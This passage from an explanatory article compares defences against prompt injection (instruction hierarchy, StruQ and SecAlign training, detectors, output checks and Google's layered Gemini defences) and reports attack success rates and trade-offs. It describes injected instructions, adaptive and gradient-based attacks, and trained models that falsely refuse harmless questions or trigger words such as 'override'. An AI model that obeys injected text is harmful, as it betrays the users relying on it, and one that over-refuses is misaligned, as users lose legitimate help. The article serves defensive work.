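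This method suits a product that does one task on a lot of text, such as a review summarizer. A small model may be enough, which lowers the running cost. But the company needs a separate model for each task, so the method doesn't work for chat, where every request is new. It also needs access to a base model, and Piet and colleagues noticed in 2023 that suppliers were tending to offer only instruction-trained models. Narrow training also doesn't stop a false claim from misleading a filter.

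### Ranking instructions by source

A support bot has to do some of what customers ask, so its developer can't train it to ignore every instruction it reads. OpenAI's answer is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and puts text from tools and web pages last. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule precisely. All possible replies are allowed at first, and each source's instruction, taken in order, narrows them to those that satisfy it. An instruction that none of the remaining replies satisfy is ignored.

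Suppose a developer forbids a bot to recommend competitors, a customer asks it to reply in French, and a product review contains an instruction to recommend a competitor. The bot should reply in French and ignore the instruction in the review.

Taken literally, the rule gives a summarizer much less protection. An email's request to include a telephone number in its summary doesn't conflict with an instruction to summarize the email, so the model could follow both. The developer has to add that nothing in the email counts as an instruction.

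Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions, which another model kept making harder. They then paid 127 people to attack the trained model, usually with a $510 bounty for those who succeeded at a given kind of task. An attack succeeded if the reply broke the higher-ranked instruction.

| Model | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per task |
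|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| After the training | 11.7% | 52 |
| After the training, with a second check of each reply | 7.1% | 43 |

The training did not lower science and mathematics scores, but it made the model slightly worse at chat. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%, and a user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The second check also requires another model call for every reply.

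Part of the training taught the model not to refuse harmless requests. Without it, the model's average resistance rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A team that measured only resistance would have chosen the less useful model. Some safeguards that protected the original GPT-5-Mini, such as repeating the developer's instruction after the user's text, did little when added to the trained model, and a few safeguards lowered both its resistance and its ability.

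### Separating the channels

Translators and summarizers never need to obey the text they process, so they can use a stricter rule and ignore every instruction in it. The StruQ method puts outside text in its own message type, and the software that assembles the prompt keeps the text inside that part. The model still has to learn from examples to ignore instructions there.

StruQ trains the model on attacked texts paired with the correct answers. SecAlign also shows it the answer the attacker wanted and trains it to prefer the correct one. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) counted an attack as successful if the model responded to the injected instruction. Attacks optimized by a program had success rates over 50% against StruQ and mostly below 10% against SecAlign.

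The first tests of SecAlign missed how much it can reduce a model's usefulness. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) applied it to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the share of ordinary assistant tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training had always put the false instruction at the end of the text, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which was often the user's own request.

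Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data and uses the model's own answers as training examples. The new version lost at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight ordinary tests. It also got much better at processing commands without obeying them, as every translator must. It successfully rephrased sentences containing commands 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. But an attack that used the model's internal gradients still got it to follow the injected instruction 47.1% of the time.

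*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar shortcuts in smaller models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. On a general-knowledge test with two harmless questions per prompt, a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused the second question 90% of the time, compared with 4% for the original model. Adding one word that often occurs in attacks, such as "override", raised false refusals by up to 50%. Customers often ask two things at once, and technical support requests can contain such words for ordinary reasons, so these models would make poor support bots.

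The latest method of this kind, published in October 2026, is much stronger. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained a model on attacks that a program had refined over as many as 240 attempts each. They also changed the formula that SecAlign uses to compare answers:

margin = β × (ln [new(correct) / ref(correct)] − ln [new(wrong) / ref(wrong)])

Here "new" is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, "ref" is the probability that a reference model gives it, and β is a constant. The strength of each training step is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^margin), so it weakens as the margin grows. SecAlign's reference is the original model given the attacked text. The attack succeeds on that model, so the model in training can soon outperform it, which widens the margin and slows training. SecPO's reference is the original model given the same text without the attack.

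Suppose that when the text is clean, the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and the attacker's answer 0.1%. When the text contains the attack, it gives the correct answer 10% and the attacker's answer 80%. With β at 0.1, the strength of a training step would be as follows.

| State of the model in training | SecAlign's reference | SecPO's reference |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, fooled like the original | 0.50 | 0.71 |
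| Later, unaffected by the attack | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The researchers tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on AgentDojo, a set of simulated assistant tasks, and gave the attacker 800 attempts per task. The attacker got the model to carry out the injected task in 78.8% of cases with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with the new method. With the new method, the model also did about as well as before on nine ordinary benchmarks. The main drawback is that training is expensive, though the team has published its attack examples for others to reuse. This may be enough protection for a translator or summarizer with no tools, but 8.8% is still high for an assistant with access to a mailbox.

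### Detecting and removing suspicious text

A detector examines the text before the main model acts on it, so a company can add one without retraining the model. But Piet and colleagues point out that deleting every suspected instruction can harm the task. For example, a summarizer can't report that a reply is due by Friday if the detector has deleted that sentence.

Some detectors look inside the model instead of at the wording. Attention Tracker measures how much attention goes to the developer's or user's instruction:

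focus = attention on the instruction / (attention on the instruction + attention on the data)

If the two amounts are 0.3 and 0.1, the focus is 0.75. An injection that reverses them lowers the focus to 0.25, and the detector raises an alarm. This works on short texts, but a long document can draw attention away from the instruction without containing an attack. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the detector on only 51 samples from AgentDojo tasks involving bank records and workplace messages, and for most models it did little better than guessing. The paper's improved version did better when it had training data from the product it was meant to protect, so a company should test any detector on its own documents before relying on it.

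Kawasaki and Lee also describe MELON, which repeats each of an assistant's steps without the user's request. If the assistant takes the same action anyway, the action probably came from an injection. MELON doubles the running cost and is of little use for a summarizer, which takes no actions to compare.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that when attackers adapted to the defence, the best attack's success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%, averaged across several defences on one small model.

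Detection suits products where a false alarm does little harm, such as Gmail's summaries. A false alarm does more harm when a filter deletes the mail it flags. The defence for phishing detectors wrongly flagged a quarter of ordinary websites when it ran on a small model. Removing text that a reader can't see is usually safer than judging what the text means, though some hidden text is useful, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

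### Limiting what a successful attack can do

A defence can also check the model's reply before the user sees it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. An attack succeeded if the model revealed a secret from its prompt. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one set-up that did not fail used ordinary program code to check each reply, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

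This check works because the program searches for a known secret. No program has a list of every false price or wrong date, so the result doesn't apply to summaries. A company can often protect the secret better by leaving it out of the prompt.

Constrained output has almost no downside for a spam filter, which only has to return a verdict, but it makes a summarizer much less useful. Limiting log summaries to templates more than halved successful attacks, though it also removed details that security staff might have wanted.

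*SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed list of allowed labels with repeated answers. The model does the task several times under different instructions. For a labelling task, the program then discards answers that aren't on the list and takes the most common of the rest. The whole process takes about 0.6 seconds per item on a powerful chip.

A majority vote without varied instructions can make a wrong answer more likely. If each of five independent answers has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 6% of the time. If an injection raises that chance to 80%, the majority is wrong 94% of the time.

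For products that can take actions, the most useful limit is on what the model can do. David C advises developers to enforce that limit with ordinary software and to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early failures may reveal them.

These limits reduce convenience. A mail assistant that loses its tools while reading a stranger's email can't accept a meeting the stranger proposes. Liu and colleagues add that rules about actions don't protect a summarizer, and that overly strict rules cause so many false alarms that users may stop using the product.

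### Google's layered defence

Google combines most of these methods in Gemini for Workspace, its office programs. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the following protections for a user who asks about their mail or files:

1. Classifiers check the emails and files that Gemini would use and exclude any with malicious instructions. If all of them contain such instructions, Gemini doesn't answer.
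2. Reminders around the remaining text tell the model to do what the user asked and ignore other instructions.
3. Google has trained the Gemini model itself on examples of attacks.
4. Other software removes suspicious links from the answer and blocks images from outside addresses, the kind of route that EchoLeak used.
5. Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions.
6. If a defence has blocked something, a notice tells the user and links to an explanation.

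The link filter and the confirmations matter most when the earlier layers fail, because they work even if the model has followed the attacker's instructions. Google was still introducing the classifiers in June 2025, which may be why Figueroa's false warning worked in Gmail in July.

According to Gavish, Google now controls the rules for links, confirmations and combinations of tools from one place, so staff can block a new attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also generates variants of each known attack, then trains its defences on some and tests them on others. It measures the effect of each defence by running the product with and without it.

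Google has not published those measurements or said how often its classifiers exclude harmless mail, so outsiders can't judge how well the layers work together. SecurityWeek reports that for the older Gemini 2.0, attackers who adapted to the defences raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases. Google DeepMind (2025) says its later training made attacks harder but that no model is completely immune.

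### The old model as a second opinion

Gmail's own filters, which Google says block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, still run alongside the Gemini defences. Any company that replaces a filter could likewise keep the old one running. How much this helps depends on how the company combines the two results.

Suppose the old filter misses 10% of phishing and flags 1% of legitimate mail, while the language model misses 4% and flags 2%. If their mistakes are independent, the results would be as follows.

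| Rule for blocking | Phishing missed | Legitimate mail flagged | Phishing missed if an injection always fools the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter alone | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Language model alone | 4% | 2% | 100% |
| Either one flags the message | 0.4% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Both flag the message | 13.6% | 0.02% | 100% |

Real filters tend to struggle with the same messages, so 0.4% is optimistic, but the last column holds regardless. The old filter limits the damage only if the language model can't overrule it. A company that lets the model cancel the old filter's alarms will get fewer complaints about lost mail, but an attacker who fools the model can then get everything through.

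A translation program can keep its old model as a fallback. If the source text ends with a question mark and the new model's translation doesn't, the program can deliver the old model's translation instead. It only has to run a second translation when the check fails. The check would catch many cases where the new model answers a question instead of translating it, but not a changed date or price.

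### Choosing between the two kinds of model

Whether a migration is worthwhile depends on more than how often attacks succeed:

monthly gain = mistakes avoided × cost of a mistake − successful attacks × cost of an attack − cost of the controls

Suppose a company translates 100,000 customer complaints a month. A language model makes 1,000 fewer serious mistakes than the old translator, and each mistake costs $2 to sort out. Ten complaints a month contain an injection, half of the injections work, and the controls cost $500.

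| What happens to the translation | Cost of a successful attack | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|
| An employee reads it and checks the customer's account | $50 | $1,250 |
| Software reads it and pays refunds automatically | $1,000 | −$3,500 |

Both rows have the same model and attack success rate. They differ only in how the output is used, which the company can change more easily than it can improve the model. The second row is probably too favourable, because attackers who learned that the trick worked would send more than ten complaints a month.

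A fixed-function model is usually the better choice when the task rarely changes, the company has plenty of labelled examples, and other software acts on the result without a person checking it. Examples include filtering familiar spam and translating strangers' text for an automated system. Answering routine questions, such as where a parcel is, also qualifies as long as somebody has approved the wording.

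A general model is worth the extra controls when the old product fails often and those failures matter. It can recognize phishing unlike anything in the company's labelled mail, answer questions that nobody planned for, and condense a long thread. The case for it is strongest when users can check its output against the original and the model has no power to spend money, send messages or search private files. If a product needs those powers and has to read strangers' text without supervision, better translations or summaries are unlikely to make up for the risk.

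Some products can combine scripted answers with a language model. DPD's older bot handled about a third of queries with approved answers, and a company with a similar bot could send only the remaining questions to a model. Most customers with routine questions would then get an answer that an employee had approved. But an attacker could still reach the model by asking something unusual, so it would need the same limits on what it can do as a model that answered every question. The company would also have to keep the old scripts up to date, as Woolworths learned.
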